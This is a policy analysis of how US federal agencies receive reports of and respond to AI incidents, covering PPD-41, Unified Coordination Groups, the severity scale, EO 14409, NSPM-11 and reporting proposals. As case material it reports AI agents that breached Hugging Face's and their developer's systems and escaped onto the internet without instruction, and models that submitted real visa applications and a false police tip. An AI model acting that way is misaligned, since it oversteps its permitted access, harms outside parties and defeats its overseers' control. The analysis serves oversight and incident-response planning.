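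Notifying the government is the ninth of ten practices in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. According to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, developers can report to the three agencies both control incidents and near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. The guidance also calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the AI agents did and analyse the root cause. If companies followed it, it would yield far better information than the state laws. But it doesn't specify which of the three agencies should act on a report.

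A developer might also be unsure who will read its incident report. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISSI, NIST's AI centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The White House is planning its own reporting channel. In October the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and gave Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Force, the job of designing a reporting system. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the meeting where Michael got the job did not cover new laws or rules, and according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials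 to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the Force has no statutory authority. A company that reports late might displease the government but would not yet face a penalty.

On 12 November Michael told the Force that he was making progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The Force's 120-day window began in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), so it closes in February 2027.

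The same meeting discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Much of their current protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) proposes that Congress extend the act to cover AI risks explicitly, including models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

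Other government efforts focus more on weaknesses and threats than on incidents. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. The Department of Homeland Security has planned a centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats across infrastructure sectors, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*. Both might help a company prevent future attacks, but neither is an obvious place to report an attack under way.

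An industry proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes closer. It would take confidential reports of incidents and near-misses, notify affected organisations and look for controls that fail repeatedly. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it with NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation and stresses that no single company should control SAFE's findings. Hugging Face helped write the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the contributors the foundation names, and without the leading developers the exchange would receive reports mostly from those harmed by their systems. SAFE also could not require anyone to report.

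The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) already runs an information-sharing exchange for its members, but affected parties outside the industry don't take part. Members share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. FMF keeps this exchange separate from mandatory incident reporting and warns legislators not to write rules under which sharing information could accidentally trigger a reporting duty. The warning is reasonable, because if a note to a rival's security team could start a legal deadline, lawyers would want to approve every note.

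Developers can also publish incidents themselves. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Publication makes the information available to everyone at once, but the developer chooses what to disclose and when.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in. CNAS describes it as a mandatory disclosure requirement for significant AI risks and incidents. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

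Newer bills are broader. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious ones on 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to the SAFE exchange. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. That regulator would be a natural recipient of incident reports. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so developers might have to report to both federal and state governments.

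### How early and how broadly to report

The best argument for broad reporting is that so much has stayed hidden. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited by CNAS, points out that companies feel more pressure to disclose an incident that harms an outsider than one that stays within their own systems. Yet the early warnings of the July breach were all incidents that stayed within a company's own systems. The Express Tribune reported that AI companies have since disclosed a series of other escapes, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

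Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October appear to fit none of the four categories in the state definition. In the first, according to Hoefer, a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. In the second, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Neither event injured anyone, and nothing suggests that either model was deceiving Anthropic to escape its controls.

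The Philadelphia case also shows the limits of short deadlines. Anthropic told the police about the tip in early October, after a delay of more than two months, but it had only detected the tip in late September. A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have shortened the delay by a few days at most, while better monitoring could have eliminated nearly all of it.

Broad reporting requirements take up developers' time, possibly just when their engineers are trying to stop an incident. Arnold and Llerena sensibly propose that the less work a report requires, the more kinds of events can trigger one. They would also allow more relaxed deadlines for many events, "including those like the Hugging Face breach". That is probably a mistake, because Hugging Face spent a week investigating an attacker it could not identify. A slow schedule suits incidents that stay inside the developer's systems,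 but once an agent has reached someone else's, the developer should send a first notice within hours.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because a candid report can also be used as evidence against the company. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) offers a workable compromise: it keeps the report out of court but leaves the underlying logs and emails available to investigators. Congress or the states could adopt the same rule for AI developers without making prosecutors' work much harder.

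The most serious objection is that reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for problems, because a deadline that starts at discovery never starts if a company discovers nothing. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in duties that depend on a risk assessment, since a company can avoid them by assessing less, and they recommend minimum standards for the assessments. CNAS proposes that developers report on their monitoring systems as well as their incidents. Together these ideas suggest requiring every frontier developer to file regular reports, even when it has no incidents to declare. A regulator could then distinguish between a company that has good monitoring and few incidents and one that is not looking for incidents.

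The government can also discourage companies from looking for incidents by how it treats those that report them. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and within days the Super Intelligence Force publicly warned about late notification. The delay deserved criticism, but a rival with worse monitoring and nothing to disclose received none.

A broad reporting duty also needs a recipient that can connect reports about the same incident. An office with reports from both Hugging Face and OpenAI might have matched them before the companies did on 20 July. But under SB 53 the developer reports to a state, while under CIRCIA the affected party will report to CISA. CISA comes closest to receiving both reports, because developers can also notify it under the October guidance, but that guidance is voluntary and the CIRCIA duty has not yet taken effect.

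## How federal cyber policy assigns lead agencies

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama signed on 26 July 2016, names a lead agency for each part of the federal response to a serious cyber incident. A company that finds an intruder in its network may call the FBI, CISA or both, and the directive determines what those agencies do next and which of them coordinates the others. PPD-41 does not mention AI, so it covers an AI incident only if it is also a cyber incident.

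The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) is a presidential directive, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It places no duties on companies and does not change any agency's legal powers. Its principles and division of labour apply to every cyber incident, however small, but it provides for lead agencies and a formal coordinating group only when an incident is "significant".

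### What counts as a cyber incident

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as a network event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" computers, networks, the data they hold or the infrastructure they run. This means that someone or something has tampered with a system, exposed its contents or stopped it working, or is about to. A weakness that an attacker could exploit may also count.

PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident does not require an intruder or a motive. The 2016 directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks. The July breach of Hugging Face was therefore a cyber incident from the moment the agents entered the company's servers, whether or not a person had sent them. The incident arguably began six days earlier, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken control of its package server. On this point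 the directive suits AI agents better than California's SB 53 does, because nobody has to decide whether a model was deceiving its developer. But PPD-41 does not cover a chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug dose to a patient, because that does not jeopardise a computer.

Under PPD-41, a cyber incident or group of related incidents is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to US national security interests, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public confidence, civil liberties, or health and safety of the American people. This threshold is low and flexible, because the harm only has to be likely and "public confidence" could cover almost any failure that frightens enough people. California instead defines catastrophic risk using fixed numbers of casualties and dollars. Fixed numbers are easier to enforce against a company, but officials using PPD-41 have to decide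 on the first day whether an incident is significant, when nobody can count the damage.

Under the Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), an incident on the government's own networks also counts automatically as a significant cyber incident if it is a "major incident" under federal information security law.

### The principles

The directive has five principles: government and companies share responsibility, the response should match the risk, responders should respect the affected party, agencies should act together, and the response should help the affected party recover.

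Under the principle of acting together, whichever federal agency first learns of a cyber incident must rapidly notify the other relevant agencies, so an affected party should not need to work out which one to call. When Hugging Face reported its breach to the FBI in July, the FBI should have told CISA, but nothing public shows whether it did.

Respect for the affected party mostly concerns publicity. Federal responders protect the details of the incident and generally let the affected party decide what to tell other companies and the public. If the government has a strong reason to make its own statement, it coordinates with the affected party as far as possible. This deference makes companies more willing to ask for help, but it could work badly in an AI-caused incident because the directive does not distinguish the victim from the company whose system did the damage. OpenAI's agents also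 broke into one of OpenAI's own research clusters in July, so OpenAI could have asked for the same deference as Hugging Face.

During recovery, the directive requires responders to balance the needs of investigators, national security and public safety against a quick return to normal operations. It does not rank these priorities, so agencies must decide case by case whether to watch an intruder or remove it.

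### Police, firefighters and intelligence analysts

In any cyber incident, federal agencies must pursue three lines of effort at the same time: threat response, asset response and intelligence support. On the day Obama signed the directive, two Department of Homeland Security officials compared the first two to the work of police and firefighters at a suspicious fire. The FBI, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations would handle threat response, like the police, by identifying and catching the attacker. The department's cyber centre would handle asset response, like the firefighters, by finding and removing the intruder and helping to rebuild the network more safely.

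| Line of effort | Main tasks | Lead agency in a significant incident |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigate at the site, collect evidence, identify the attacker, find other victims, disrupt the attack | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force |
| Asset response | Help the affected party protect and repair its systems, warn others with the same weakness, assess the risk to the wider sector | Department of Homeland Security, in 2016 through its National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center and now through CISA |
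| Intelligence support | Build a picture of the threat, analyse trends, find gaps in knowledge, help to weaken the adversary | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center |

A fourth line of effort applies when the affected party is a federal agency. The agency has to keep its own operations going, protect people's privacy, meet its legal duties and answer the press and Congress. A private company normally handles these tasks without federal help.

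The directive puts the FBI in charge of threat response because significant incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. That reasoning was sensible in 2016 and still is for most attacks. It is weaker when the intruder is an AI agent that nobody directed, though the FBI would still be useful while investigators were finding out whether anyone had directed it.

Investigators and technical responders have to work together at a cyber incident, as police and firefighters do at a fire. Responders who restore a server too quickly may destroy evidence, and an investigator who seals it off may keep a hospital offline. PPD-41 therefore requires the two groups to share information and coordinate their work at the site. The fire comparison is inexact, because a fire crew can enter a burning building without the owner's consent, while CISA gives companies technical help when they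 request it. The comparison also leaves out fires caused by a faulty heater, where the important decision is whether to take the heater off the market, and PPD-41 doesn't assign that kind of decision to anyone.

The annex makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for both threat and asset response on the military's network, and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for both on the intelligence agencies' networks. If an AI agent escaped into a Pentagon system, the agencies that usually lead the response would play a supporting role.

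### How a Unified Coordination Group forms

For a significant incident, the three lead agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG), a temporary body that deals with that incident or a set of related incidents.

1. An agency learns of the incident and notifies the others.
2. Officials judge whether the incident is significant.
3. Someone with the right to do so calls for a UCG. Three White House bodies can order one: the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which consists of cabinet-level officials; its Deputies Committee; and the Cyber Response Group, a standing interagency body. Any two agencies that regularly attend the Cyber Response Group can also request one.
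4. In one case, the government has to form a UCG. The Secretary of Homeland Security keeps a list of infrastructure operators for which a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. A significant incident that affects them triggers a UCG without a request.
5. The three lead agencies take their seats, along with the department responsible for any sector that the incident affects or is likely to affect. Every responding agency must assign senior executives, staff and resources.
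6. The UCG sets priorities, shares information, coordinates public statements and brings in any agency that should be involved.
7. The UCG dissolves when one agency can manage what remains, or when the agencies no longer need special procedures for coordinating.
8. The chair of the Cyber Response Group orders a review of how the UCG performed. The report is due within 30 days, and agencies must change their plans where it shows they should.

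Companies and state governors cannot request a Unified Coordination Group (UCG). A developer that had lost control of a model would need to persuade two federal agencies, or the White House, that the situation justified one. The regular members of the Cyber Response Group include the Departments of Commerce and Energy, so Commerce, which oversees NIST and its AI centre, could request a UCG with one other member agency, even if the FBI and CISA did not agree.

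The sector seats go to what the government now calls sector risk management agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA coordinates work across them while delegating some to other agencies. For example, the Department of Energy handles energy and the Treasury financial services. The 2016 annex gives information technology to Homeland Security. An AI developer most naturally belongs in that sector, and the department would then hold both the asset response seat and the sector seat. If the developer's AI agent had disrupted a bank, the Treasury would join as well.

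PPD-41 also lets a UCG include states, foreign governments, non-profit organisations and companies. In an AI incident, the developer would be hard to leave out, because it has the logs and knows how to stop the system. But it would then be in the same group as the FBI while the FBI decided whether to investigate it. PPD-41 has no rule for this conflict of interest.

If the incident causes physical damage, the annex directs the UCG to combine with the group managing the physical effects under the government's general disaster plan. If an AI agent opened the valves at a water plant, for example, a joint group would respond, with emergency managers dealing with the flood and cyber responders dealing with the plant's computers.

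The UCG does not change any agency's authority or chain of command, and each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. The UCG must protect intelligence sources, criminal investigations, privacy and companies' sensitive information. Its members can agree that a developer should shut down a model, but PPD-41 gives the UCG no power to require this.

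### The White House group above it

The Cyber Response Group (CRG) coordinates policy and strategy, while a Unified Coordination Group (UCG) coordinates operations. When agencies in a UCG cannot agree, the CRG resolves the dispute. The CRG also receives regular updates, considers what the government should say in public and sends recommendations to more senior officials when it needs their decision. The bodies above it are, in ascending order, the Deputies Committee, the Principals Committee and the National Security Council, which the president chairs.

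In 2016 the Obama administration made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or "an equivalent successor", chair of the Cyber Response Group (CRG). The other regular participants came from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secret Service, the FBI and its joint task force, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Federal Communications Commission could attend by invitation.

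This structure is meant to prevent two problems that a UCG alone could not. Agencies with different priorities can block each other indefinitely if nobody above them can decide, and an agency may run out of people. Every regular CRG member must therefore prepare "enhanced coordination procedures", a plan for adding leaders, staff and office space when an incident exceeds the agency's normal capacity. The plan must name a trained senior executive to oversee the agency's part in a UCG. It cannot supply specialists the agency does not have, and CISA had lost at least a third of its staff by March 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026).

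### The severity scale

Officials rate cyber incidents from 0 to 5 on a common scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews, Newsweek, November 2026) describes the levels and their colours. The right-hand column below follows CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update*, published for comment in 2024.

| Level | Colour | Meaning | Effect under the draft plan |
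|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | The plan does not apply |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | The plan does not apply |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences | Agencies may use some of the plan's structures |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety, the economy or similar interests | The incident is significant; agencies may form a UCG |
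| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | The same |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives | The same |

An incident counts as significant at Level 3 or above. A significant incident automatically triggers a Unified Coordination Group (UCG) only if it affects operators on the Department of Homeland Security's list.

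The scale gives agencies common terms for describing incidents, but it does not measure them. CISA calls it a qualitative baseline and tells users to weigh an incident's scope and scale as well as the type of activity. Many sector agencies have written their own versions since 2016. Under the draft, the CRG's member agencies would set the level by consensus. If they disagreed, the National Security Council would decide.

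The July breach would have been hard to place on the severity scale. By 16 July, Hugging Face had expelled the intruder and knew of stolen code and credentials at only one company, which looks like Level 2. Five days later, the public learned that a leading developer's agents had carried out the breach without being instructed to. The damage at Hugging Face had not grown, but the case for Level 3 was now much stronger, because other agents might be doing the same elsewhere and public confidence had suffered. Agencies would miss this kind of change if they applied the scale only once, when the first report arrived.

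The halt of all US flights on 13 November 2026 is an easier case. Grounding flights nationwide has a measurable effect on the economy, and a telecommunications malfunction can be a cyber incident even without an attack. Officials could have rated the incident and formed a UCG that afternoon without knowing whether AI was involved.

The Cyber Response and Recovery Act has its own category of "significant incident," separate from the one in PPD-41. The Secretary of Homeland Security can declare one, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, after finding that the resources otherwise available are probably not enough. The declaration opens a special fund that CISA administers, and it lasts 120 days unless the secretary renews it or ends it early. A Level 3 rating does not by itself establish that resources are insufficient, so an incident can be significant under PPD-41 without making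 the fund available.

### SolarWinds, December 2020

The best-known UCG dealt with the SolarWinds compromise. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which gave them access to government and private networks that used the software.

The incident easily qualified as significant because it involved a suspected foreign intelligence service inside federal networks, which meant likely harm to national security. An agency's declaration of a "major incident" would also have met the test. The National Security Council activated the process that created the UCG, according to PubKGroup, a legal news service, so no pair of agencies had to request one.

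On 16 December 2020, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced the group and promised to "coordinate a whole-of-government response to this significant cyber incident", as quoted in Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack*. These were the three lead agencies that PPD-41 prescribes, with CISA replacing the older Homeland Security centre. The FBI was to investigate, CISA was to help affected organisations remove the intruder, and the intelligence director's office was to assemble what the agencies knew about the attacker.

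Press reports already pointed to Russia, but the government did not name a culprit in the joint statement. It had organised its response before it was ready to accuse anyone, and it would have to do the same in an AI incident.

The compromise also shows that a UCG takes over little of the agencies' authority. Each hacked agency kept the final decision on when to restart its own systems. When an incident affects several agencies, the annex requires the White House budget office and the leads for threat and asset response to give a joint written recommendation, but the agency that owns the system can reject it. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies remained responsible for their own networks.

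The directive's 30-day review should show what such a group did well and badly, but the report goes to the CRG, and neither PPD-41 nor its annex requires anyone to publish it. The SolarWinds UCG was unusual in being announced. PubKGroup noted that the government had used UCGs several times in the previous four years but had rarely acknowledged them. The lack of any announcement in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that no UCG met over the Hugging Face breach. Because announcements are rare, outsiders also have few cases from which to judge whether the system works.

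### The national plan and its unfinished update

PPD-41 is only a few pages long and leaves most practical matters to a separate document, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. An early draft of that plan dates from 2009, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, but the government completed it only after Obama ordered a review in 2016. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for an update, and CISA released a draft on 16 December 2024. It was the first proposed change since 2016, according to The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*.

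The draft would keep PPD-41's division of labour and add institutions created since Obama signed it. These include CISA, which Congress created in 2018, and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. The draft would let CISA use the collaborative to convene agencies and companies, including non-members, for a single incident. This could be the more useful structure for many AI incidents, because it does not depend on a Level 3 rating or a White House decision. But it would coordinate only asset response, and companies would take part voluntarily.

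Much of the draft concerns who makes the main decisions in each of two phases, detection and response. During detection, for example, officials decide how severe the incident is and whether to form a UCG. During the response, the UCG sets shared priorities, and the lead agencies agree on when to act and when to stop. CISA could also serve as the UCG's secretariat. The draft covers only the cyber side of an incident and leaves injuries and physical damage to the general emergency management system. It has no section on AI.

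The most revealing part is a list of 11 tasks that CISA says remain after the plan itself. They include:

- a concept of operations for the UCG, covering how it starts, who takes part and how it works
- a national process for scoring severity
- named staff and offices to support a UCG
- training and exercises for the people who would take part
- secure communication tools and information-sharing agreements with partners.

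The 2016 annex ordered the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to submit a concept of operations for the UCG within 180 days, but either they never finished it or it had gone out of date by 2024. The missing scoring process matters just as much, because the whole structure depends on agreeing that an incident has reached Level 3. Agencies had had a severity scale for eight years, but according to CISA they still needed a national method for applying it.

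CISA consulted widely on the update. Its newsletter about the work, *New and Noteworthy* (2024), reported that the planning team included 60 organisations and that staff had held more than 152 other meetings and events with outside groups. CISA (2024) at first gave the public until 15 January 2025 to comment, then extended the deadline to 14 February. It intended to revise the plan every two years.

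CISA has not published a final version of the updated plan. Its project page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered only the draft in August 2025, and Matthews still called it a draft in November 2026. The 2016 plan therefore remains current. If CISA had finished the update in early 2025 as it intended, the next revision would be due about now.

Parts of the draft are out of date. For example, it relies on the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents and recommend improvements, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while the draft was still open for comment.

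### Whether PPD-41 is still in force

PPD-41 very probably remains in force in December 2026. Presidential directives usually stay in effect until a later president revokes or replaces them, and there is no public sign that President Trump has done either. Officials have also continued to base their planning on it. When a participant in a 2024 CISA listening session asked about changes to the directive, the agency answered that it was "not aware of any plan to update PPD-41".

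Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (December 2025) reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the White House planned to re-examine its basic policies on cyber operations and on responding to major attacks. PYMNTS, a business news site, summarised that report and named PPD-41 among the policies under review. The review also included National Security Memorandum 22, the current basis for assigning agencies to infrastructure sectors, so it could change both the lead agencies and the sector departments that join them.

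The administration's cyber strategy, published on 6 March 2026, set broad goals and left specific directives for later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* noted that the promised action plan did not appear to have been released with it.

A replacement could exist without the public knowing. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, another policy in the review, is classified, and the White House could keep a new response directive secret too. Secrecy would be a poor choice here because a company under attack needs to know which agencies will respond and what each can do, and a state emergency office that receives a report from an AI developer needs to know which federal agency to call.

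## Which agencies hold AI security duties today

Since 2025 the White House has given federal agencies many new AI security duties, but most involve finding software flaws and testing models before anything goes wrong. It has added very little on incident response, so agencies still rely on PPD-41 and their older powers for that. Most of the new duties come from two June 2026 documents, Executive Order 14409 and a national security memorandum called NSPM-11. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump created in October, may change the arrangement again by February 2027.

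### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short section on federal capacity for AI incident response. Its premise is that AI systems will sometimes fail and that agencies should prepare so that a failure does little damage to critical services. The text, which an online policy archive reproduces as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends three actions:

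- NIST, including CAISI, should help incident response teams to prepare for AI.
- The government should revise the playbooks that CISA writes for federal agencies. An agency's security chief would then have to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI.
- The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

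The plan also calls for Homeland Security to lead an information-sharing centre for AI threats and to publish guidance for companies on responding to them. None of these actions has a deadline.

NIST has made the most visible progress on the plan. It held the May 2026 workshop and helped to write the October guidance, but it has not yet revised SP 800-61, its general manual on cyber incidents. Homeland Security has planned its centre, but it is unclear whether the centre has opened or whether anyone has revised CISA's playbooks. Revising the playbooks would matter most for deciding who responds, because they would then set out when every civilian agency should call CAISI. The revision would not directly help a private company in Hugging Face's position.

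### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), divides the main work among four bodies.

The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. CISA must issue binding directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal networks. It must also help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA together design a way for the government to examine powerful models early. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consulting role in that work.

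The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises on almost every task but leads none. He may have more influence than this suggests. His office reportedly led much of the drafting, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

The early examination of models would work as follows:

1. The three agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and they set a threshold.
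2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting others. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

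The scheme was due by 1 August. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order bars using this section to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

It would probably have done little about the July breach even if it had been ready, because the 30-day window depends on a planned release and OpenAI never meant to release its prototype. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, identified this weakness on the day the White House published the order. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, he urged the NSA to include models that companies keep for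 internal use. By the day the order came out, OpenAI's agents had already been getting onto the internet for a week.

Early testing could still help responders later, because an agency that had measured a model's hacking skills would know what an escaped agent could probably reach. The order provides for sharing results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention the party affected by an incident, which would need them most urgently.

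Only one duty in the order clearly begins after an incident. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. This duty suits crimes people commit with AI better than a breach like the one in July, which no person directed.

### NSPM-11

The companion memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is dated 5 June. It covers AI in what it calls the national security enterprise, meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, including the director of the FBI and the National Cyber Director, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees CAISI.

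The NSA's AI Security Center received the task closest to the work of frontier developers. Together with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, it is to partner with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, helping to vet staff and securing data centres. A company in such a partnership would at least have a contact at the NSA, but the memorandum does not make the centre a response team.

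The intelligence director, the Pentagon and the NSA must also write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, in coordination with Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. The strategy was due by early October. Four officials, including the National Cyber Director, review it before publication.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether caused by an attack or a malfunction. But the public text never uses the term again, so it doesn't assign this work to anyone. A classified annex due in early September may assign it, but the companies and states that would need to know who is responsible cannot read the annex.

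The definition also fits the July breach poorly, because the performance of OpenAI's agents was not degraded. An agency that used it would be ready for a model that had stopped working or leaked its data, but much less ready for one that was working well against the wrong target.

One policy in the memorandum could complicate containment. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The policy is meant to stop a supplier from switching off a tool in wartime, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in such a model might need permission before disabling or materially changing it.

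A separate White House memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, covers the security of classified and military networks and sets out the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for these systems. The NSA's role is therefore much clearer when an AI agent gets into a classified network than when it gets into a private company's network.

### Duties before and after an incident

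The table separates the preventive duties of 2025 and 2026 from each body's response duties, most of which date from PPD-41 or earlier law.

| Body | Before a release or an attack | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads the vulnerability clearinghouse; helps design the benchmark and early access | Sector department if a bank or other financial company is affected |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered"; helps developers protect their models | May receive voluntary reports; protects national security systems |
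| CISA | Directs the defence of civilian agencies; helps local operators get tools; helps design the benchmark | Leads technical help to affected parties; may receive voluntary reports |
| NIST and CAISI | Write standards for response teams; give advice on the benchmark | May receive voluntary reports |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on most tasks in the order; reviews the joint strategy | No new duty in the June documents |
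| Justice Department and FBI | None in the order | Investigate; give priority to prosecuting AI-enabled hacking |
| Director of National Intelligence | Gathers intelligence on foreign AI; helps write the joint strategy | Leads intelligence support |

Under the October guidance, developers may send voluntary reports to NIST, the NSA and CISA. CISA can send technical help, the NSA may recognise a foreign attacker, and NIST can study how the agent got past its limits. A developer whose agent has entered another company's network needs CISA first, because only CISA has the job of helping that company. The FBI, which leads threat response under PPD-41, did not co-write the guidance, so a developer that followed it could report to all three agencies and still depend on one of them to tell the FBI.

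The guidance also returned NIST to a central role. In June, NIST was an adviser to the other agencies, and four months later it co-wrote the government's main advice on AI agent incidents. Horizon had noticed that agencies' roles were shifting within weeks of the order, as Commerce regained some of the importance it had seemed to lose, and expected the list of leading agencies to change again within six months.

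### The clearinghouse, or Gold Eagle

The administration opened Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the executive order required, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline and a day after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its systems. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) described Gold Eagle as a joint effort by the Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon, open-source groups and infrastructure companies that would use existing powers and resources. It said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving vulnerability reports.

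The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to cope with the number of software flaws that AI can now find. Companies and researchers submit flaws, and the clearinghouse checks that they are real, removes duplicates, decides which matter most and helps distribute the repairs. Reports enter through VINCE, an online system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. There, software sorts them for the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established team that helps software makers and researchers handle newly discovered flaws. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA described Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE, which sounds much more modest than the "unprecedented" coordination the White House described.

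The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how the work would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them.

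A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that specialists doubted the clearinghouse could handle the volume. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, said that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts. The article reported that submissions could wait weeks or months. Moussouris also warned that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for fiscal year 2027.

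They were more hopeful about telling people which software flaws to fix first. Unlike a small water utility, the government knows which industries foreign hackers are studying. In March, the security firm Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after hackers began exploiting a flaw, so better priorities could prevent real damage.

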